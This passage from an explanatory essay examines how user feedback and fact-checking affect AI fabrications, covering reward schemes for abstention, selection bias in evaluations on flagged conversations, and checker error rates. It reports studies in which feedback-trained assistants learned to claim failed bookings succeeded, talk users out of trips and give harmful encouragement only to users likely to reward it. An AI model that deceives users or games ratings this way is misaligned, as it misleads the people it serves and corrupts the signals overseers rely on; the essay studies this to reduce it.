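With the newer model but the information withheld again, accuracy never rose much above chance, although it no longer fell as the reward increased. The original result therefore depended partly on the older model or on other details of the setup.

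The objections also have limits. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short, but they did not retrain the model for that task. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that user feedback has already had this effect in a released product. They question how strong the effect is when developers train on annotators' judgements in the normal way.

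The flawed setup is more relevant to fabrications than to most other purposes, because the model often could not know the answer and the reward model had no source to check. The same is true when a taxpayer asks for a decision that does not exist and rates the reply without looking it up. The experiment suggests that under these conditions, training produces better arguments for wrong answers. But the model had to pick one of two answers, so the experiment can't show whether it would have learned to abstain if allowed.

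### A failed booking that the user cannot see

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant in four settings. In one, a user asks it to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The assistant can admit the failure or hide it.

The researchers had language models play the users and rate the assistant with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these ratings with a version of KTO, then repeated the process with the new model. The users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned a booking error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, talk users out of the trip, or keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. Across the four settings, harmful behaviour appeared within a few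 rounds, though the original model had almost always behaved well.

The formula predicts this because the user can't notice the lie while rating it. That makes n zero, so ratings favour the lie as long as believed answers sometimes earn a thumbs-up. A real traveller would discover the truth at the airport or earlier, but the rating would already be in the training data.

The other settings involved flattery and harmful advice. In simulated therapy conversations, the researchers set only 2% of users to reward harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while behaving appropriately with the rest. An assistant could presumably learn in the same way to invent sources only for people who seem unlikely to check them, although nobody tested that.

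Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it was up to 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change.

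The researchers had no human participants and designed their simulated users to reward bad behaviour in certain situations. The results therefore show what training on such ratings can do, but not how often real users give them. The booking setting is the easiest to apply to real users, since it assumes only that people are annoyed by failure and can't see what the software did. The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 suggests that the risk isn't limited to simulations.

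### When errors are easy to notice

By the same formula, user ratings can help in subjects where people quickly discover errors. If users notice 95% of invented functions in code and the other values stay the same, ratings favour a guess only when the assistant has at least a 56% chance of being right. Training on those ratings would therefore discourage most wild guesses.

It would also reward learning the right answer. The average score of a guess is

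u − (1 − p) × n × (u + d),

so the benefit of greater accuracy is proportional to the noticing rate. Raising the chance of being right from 20% to 80% adds 0.068 to the score if users notice 95% of errors, but less than 0.004 if they notice 5%.

Experiments in which the reward depended on the truth fit this prediction. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy also rose once the reward model was given the passage. OpenAI notes that training on human feedback has reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers, errors that an attentive annotator has a fair chance of recognising.

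A product that covers many subjects will have both kinds of error. Ratings could make an assistant more careful about code but bolder about case law. Caution learned from code might carry over to law, but the ratings on legal answers would discourage it.

### Training that rewards abstention

Developers can teach a model to abstain by scoring its answers against known facts. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With these scores, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the guess has a better than even chance of being right.

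The training method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An abstention scores higher than an invented fact, and a correct answer scores higher than both. With a simpler reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else, abstentions and inventions score the same, so training does not favour abstaining over inventing.

The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average results on four sets of factual questions, which it answered without looking anything up. The last column covers responses that were neither right nor wrong.

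| Training | Wrong | Right | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None, prompting only | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 57.8% | 20.7% | 21.5% |
| +1 if correct, −1 otherwise | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| +1 if correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 if wrong | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% |

The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The simpler reward produced the most correct answers but also the most wrong ones, and the model stopped abstaining. When the model could consult retrieved documents, the three-way reward cut wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% and raised correct ones from 37.7% to 44.4%. In the same setting, training on human feedback lowered wrong answers only to 49.6%.

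A fixed reward of this kind can also make models abstain too often, so its size seems to need tuning. *KARL* (2026) reports that models sometimes began abstaining so often early in training that their accuracy fell and did not recover. While a model is still weak, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining repeatedly earns the highest reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

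Another approach lets the model answer but rewards it for stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combined a reward for correctness with a penalty called the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a model with a 20% chance of being right, the penalty would average 0.8 if it claimed certainty but only 0.16 if it stated 20%. The method improved both accuracy and how well stated confidence matched actual results.

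All these rewards penalise an error whether or not a user would have noticed it, which is equivalent to setting n to 1 in the formula. This is possible because the training questions have known answers. Someone would have to establish that the invented decision in the taxpayer example does not exist before giving it a −1.

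## Using thumbs-down reports to choose what gets fact-checked

Checking every answer for invented facts would be far too expensive, so a company has to choose which ones to check. Thumbs-downs can help it choose, even if they are too unreliable to use directly as a reward. The company can use these reports to pick answers, then have a human or automated fact-checker label them.

Fact-checking the reported answers makes mistaken complaints much less harmful. If the taxpayer presses thumbs-down because the assistant correctly told him that his case was weak, the fact-checker finds nothing wrong. The company has wasted a fact-check but has not labelled a true answer as bad. Fabrications that nobody reports remain a problem, because they never reach the fact-checker.

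### From a report to a checked answer

A bare thumbs-down is a poor way to choose which answers to fact-check. In the earlier invented example, it turned up hardly more fabrications than a random sample would. Reports marked "not factually correct" worked much better, since half of them were about fabrications.

The company then filters the reports, since many complaints give a fact-checker nothing to check. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints that users had typed in real conversations. A language model judged that only 47.9% of them would apply to anyone asking the same question. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has added a requirement rather than found an error. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the model's decisions in a sample, so such a filter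 works fairly well but probably discards some valid reports.

Next, the fact-checker looks up the claims in the answer. For the taxpayer's answer, they search the tribunal's published decisions for the name and reference number. The check also identifies which of the twelve sentences was false, information the thumbs-down didn't provide.

To train on the result, the company can pair the false answer with a corrected one. If no helpful decision exists, the company can write that in the corrected answer, which gives the assistant an example of what to say instead. Because both answers respond to the same question, the topic and the user's mood don't affect the comparison.

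Companies can also correct comparisons they already have. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) describes a method that starts from about 80,000 pairs of answers, each with one marked as better. GPT-4o-mini labelled every answer as factual or not, and the researchers swapped the preference wherever the preferred answer was less factual. If an annotator had preferred an invented tribunal decision to an honest "I know of none", this method would reverse the choice, provided GPT-4o-mini recognised the invention.

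The company can instead put checked conversations into a fixed test set. Each new model answers the questions that led to the flagged errors, and a fact-checker counts its mistakes. The company should keep these conversations out of training, or a new model may do well only because it has learned the test answers.

### How OpenAI has used flagged conversations

OpenAI has used user-flagged conversations since at least GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it tackled false claims about the world by collecting ChatGPT data that users had flagged as not factual and "additional labeled comparison data that we use to train our reward models". This wording leaves open whether the flagged conversations themselves went into training, who labelled the comparisons, and whether they looked anything up. OpenAI also reviewed flagged data and made it into a "factual" evaluation set.

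OpenAI used GPT-4 itself, without needing user reports, to catch answers that add false details to a text supplied by the user. GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed the hallucinations in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version. If it found no more, OpenAI used the original and the rewrite as a comparison for the reward model. Otherwise GPT-4 repeated the process up to five times. This check is easier to automate because the model already has the text to check against, whereas checking an answer to the taxpayer's question requires a search outside the conversation.

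After these measures, GPT-4 scored about 60% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, up from 30% for an earlier version. OpenAI does not say how much the flagged conversations contributed to the improvement. Avoiding common misconceptions is also a different skill from not inventing a reference number.

According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the model that became ChatGPT's default in May 2026 made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on especially challenging conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. On high-stakes prompts in areas such as medicine, law and finance, it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims.

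OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, gives how often answers in flagged conversations contain any error and how often they repeat the error the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat flagged ones. The difference was greatest at settings that allow little time for reasoning.

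Both measures are necessary because a new assistant could avoid the flagged error by replacing the invented tribunal decision with another invention, which would leave the taxpayer no better off.

OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so their error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use. It cautions against treating them as rates for the live product.

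### Selection on past failure

Comparing models on flagged conversations can also be misleading. A conversation enters the test set because an earlier model got it wrong, which can make a later model look better than it is.

Suppose a company collects 1,000 flagged answers, all of them false, and has the same model answer the same questions again. Assistants usually choose their words partly at random, so the new answers will differ. If the model errs on 60% of the reruns, it makes 600 errors, a 40% drop even though the model has not changed. The drop occurs because some of the original errors were partly due to chance, and the company selected only answers that were false.

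The effect can be even stronger when the company counts only repetitions of the flagged error. An assistant that invents a tribunal decision may well invent a different one next time, so an unchanged model could seem to have almost stopped making the error.

To remove this effect, the company can rerun the old model and use its new answers as the baseline. In the example, the new model would have to make fewer than 600 errors to count as an improvement. OpenAI appears to have rerun GPT-5.6 Sol for the Astra card, since the card compares the models at different reasoning settings. The announcement does not say whether GPT-5.3 Instant answered the flagged questions again for the May comparison. If OpenAI used the original flagged answers as the baseline, selection alone could explain a fall of 37.3%, though OpenAI probably avoided such an elementary mistake.

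Even with reruns, the test is biased against the old model because the questions come from its weak spots. If the old model always gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and the new model always gets a different 100 wrong, the two are equally accurate. But users of the old model can flag only its errors, so on a test set built from their reports, the old model would get everything wrong and the new one everything right. The bias is less extreme in practice because obscure questions are hard for all models, so real models share many weak spots.

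OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in another test in the Astra card. The test used prompts that OpenAI had generated to get past the safety training of earlier models, and the company notes that lower scores for GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore "expected". OpenAI does not make the same point about the flagged conversations.

A fair comparison has both models write new answers to questions that the company chose without regard to any model's earlier answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports such a comparison, on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The share of factual claims containing an error was 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o, and 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3. Responses with at least one major error were 44% fewer for gpt-5-main and 78% fewer for gpt-5-thinking. The hallucination section of the Astra card covers only flagged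 conversations.

### The cause of the improvement

Astra's improvement is probably real, whatever the size of the selection effect. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran the model on its own test of knowledge and hallucination. The hallucination rate in this test is the share of wrong answers among all questions a model does not answer correctly. It fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

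But these results do not show that user ratings caused the improvement. OpenAI describes the flagged conversations as a test and does not say whether it also trained Astra on such reports. Astra is a generally more capable model, and OpenAI changed the text it first learned from and the grading in its later training. OpenAI also says GPT-5.5 Instant is better at deciding when to search the web, which could reduce errors even without ratings.

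A company could isolate the effect by training two otherwise identical versions of an assistant, one on answers that users had flagged and the other on the same number of randomly chosen answers. Fact-checkers would label both sets, and the company would then compare the two versions on a fresh random sample of questions. OpenAI reports no such experiment for either model.

OpenAI also leaves out much of the information needed to judge the size of the improvements. Neither the May announcement nor the Astra card states how many flagged conversations the test contained, which earlier models had written the flagged answers, whether anyone had confirmed the errors, who or what graded the new answers, or how abstentions were scored. If abstentions do not count as errors, an assistant that never answered would have a perfect score.

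Small choices in how such tests are set up can change the results a lot. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that the hallucination rates in Astra's launch announcement changed twice in little more than a day. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was therefore 66% lower than its predecessor's with the original figures and 79% lower with the temporary ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact setup, but that is a lot when the rate itself is about 4%.

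Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test. It is unclear whether the changing rates came from flagged conversations. They seem low for especially error-prone cases, so they may come from a different test.

### An audit of answers that nobody flagged

A company can estimate how many fabrications its users miss by checking a random sample of the answers they did not flag. Suppose users flag 100 of 10,000 answers, and the company checks all 100, along with 500 of the other 9,900.

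| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers | 100 | 9,900 |
| Answers checked | 100 | 500 |
| Fabrications found | 60 | 15 |
| Share of checked answers that are fabrications | 60% | 3% |
| Estimated fabrications in the whole group | 60 | 297 |

If 3% of the unflagged answers are fabrications, that is about 297 fabrications. With the 60 confirmed reports, the total is 357, so users flagged about 17% of all fabrications.

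This estimate is rough because the sample contained only 15 fabrications. The 95% confidence interval for their share of unflagged answers is about 1.8% to 4.9%, or 180 to 485 fabrications. Users may therefore have flagged between 11% and 25% of all fabrications. Checking 2,000 unflagged answers instead of 500 would roughly halve the width of the confidence interval.

The audit avoids the identification problem because the company itself decides how likely each answer is to get a check. It checks every flagged answer and one in 19.8 of the others. Inverse propensity weighting therefore works here. Each fabrication from the random sample counts 19.8 times and each flagged one counts once:

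15 × 19.8 + 60 × 1 = 357.

The company can use the same weights in training so that the reward model does not learn mainly from errors that users easily spot. But 15 heavily weighted examples give it little to learn from.

User reports still save a lot of work. The 100 flagged answers contained 60 fabrications, whereas 100 unflagged ones would contain about 3. The company would have to check about 1,700 randomly chosen answers to find 60 fabrications.

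The random sample can also show which fabrications users miss. Suppose 40 of the flagged fabrications are in code and 5 are in legal answers, while the random sample contains 2 in code and 8 in legal answers. By the same weighting, users flagged about half of all fabrications in code but only about 3% of those in law. These counts are too small to be conclusive, but they would justify checking more legal answers in the next audit. The company could then spend less effort on code, where users already flag many of the fabrications.

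### Fact-checkers that make mistakes

Checking answers by hand is slow, so companies often have language models do it. In some tests described in the GPT-5 system card, o3 listed the factual claims in an answer, looked them up on the web in batches of ten, and marked each as true, false or unsure.

OpenAI used another automated checker with web access on answers to the prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, and had people judge some of the same claims. The people and the checker agreed 75% of the time. OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the checker tended to correctly identify more errors than the people had. This is encouraging, but the people judged only claims that the checker had extracted from the answers, so the comparison could not reveal false claims that the checker had failed to extract.

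Automated checkers also disagree with each other. For the factual part of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, researchers had GPT-4o sort answers into accurate and inaccurate ones, then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 pick the most accurate answer in each group of four. They discarded about 30% of the groups because the two models disagreed. Newer models probably agree more often.

The researchers also found that reward models had more trouble with naturally occurring errors than with errors a model had been told to make. A company that tests its fact-checker only on planted errors may therefore overestimate how well it works.

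Even a low error rate matters when most answers are sound. Suppose an automated checker catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly flags 2% of sound answers as fabricated. The table applies these rates to the audit.

| | 100 flagged answers | 500 unflagged answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fabrications it condemns | 48 | 12 |
| Sound answers it condemns | about 1 | about 10 |
| Share of its condemnations that are wrong | 2% | 45% |

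Training on the unflagged answers that the checker marks false would often teach the assistant to avoid true statements. In the flagged group, almost all the answers the checker marks false really are false, because most flagged answers were false to begin with. An imperfect checker is therefore much more useful on answers that users have reported, if the reports are as accurate as in this example.

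The checker's mistakes also distort the estimate of what users miss. It condemns about 22 of the 500 unflagged answers, or 4.34% before rounding, which suggests 430 unflagged fabrications instead of 297. A company that knows the checker's error rates can correct for them in the same way that researchers correct for clicks given out of trust, by subtracting the false alarms and then dividing:

(0.0434 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.03.

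The company can measure these error rates by having people recheck a random sample of the verdicts, including answers that the checker passed. It should measure each subject separately because accuracy may vary. A checker can easily refute an invented library function by consulting the library's documentation, but failing to find a tribunal decision online does not prove that the decision was invented, since many may never have been published there.

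### Corrections typed in the next message

Many users never press the button but do complain in their next message. Such a complaint can be more useful than a thumbs-down because it may identify the error. If the taxpayer writes "there is no such case", the fact-checker knows which sentence to check first.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. In the later parts of long conversations, more than half of these messages contained feedback on the assistant's answers, most of it negative. Rephrasing a request or asking for more detail counted as feedback, so only some of these messages reported errors. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere. Negative feedback in messages therefore seems less likely than missing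 hearts to count against justified refusals.

Finding the complaints automatically was difficult. When GPT-4o-mini read whole conversations, it found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback. A newer model would presumably do better.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that had drawn complaints, either with the complaint in its prompt or from the original question alone. They trained two small models on each kind of rewrite, using conversations from each collection. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly simple questions, models trained on the rewrites that used complaints did better in three of the four comparisons and about the same in the fourth. On the harder questions in WildBench, they did worse in all four. GPT-4 judged general quality in both tests, so neither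 measured whether the models made fewer factual errors.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that complaints help more than such evaluations suggest, because AI judges fail to detect the improvement. They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by replacing a name or number with a false one, then asked two other models to improve the answers. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without help and 95.6% when a message explained what to change.

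The models also did better when told only that their answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down can convey. With this message, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89.7% of the errors. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fixed 59.5%, up from 49.2% without help. A report can therefore prompt a second look and make it slightly more effective. But every complaint in this experiment was justified, so the results do not show how often a model would make a correct answer wrong after an unjustified complaint.

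The researchers also had models revise answers from real conversations, with and without access to the user's complaint. They selected cases where only the complaint-based revision resolved the complaint, then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. It chose the complaint-based revision in 34% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash wrote the revisions, and in 54% when Qwen3-8B did.

Yet when a planted error was almost the only difference between two answers, the same judge preferred the original at least 96% of the time. It could evidently recognise many errors but gave too much weight to style when the answers differed in other ways. A company that wants to label fabrications should therefore have its checker look up individual claims rather than choose the better of two answers.

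The results are less certain for real conversations than for planted errors. In real conversations, human and automated verdicts on whether a revision had resolved a complaint agreed only weakly, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The score for planted errors was 0.81.

A false answer can also resolve a complaint. If the assistant admits that it knows of no helpful decision, and the taxpayer insists that there must be one, the assistant can resolve his complaint by inventing one. A company that trained on the revised answer without checking it would reward the kind of fabrication it was trying to remove.
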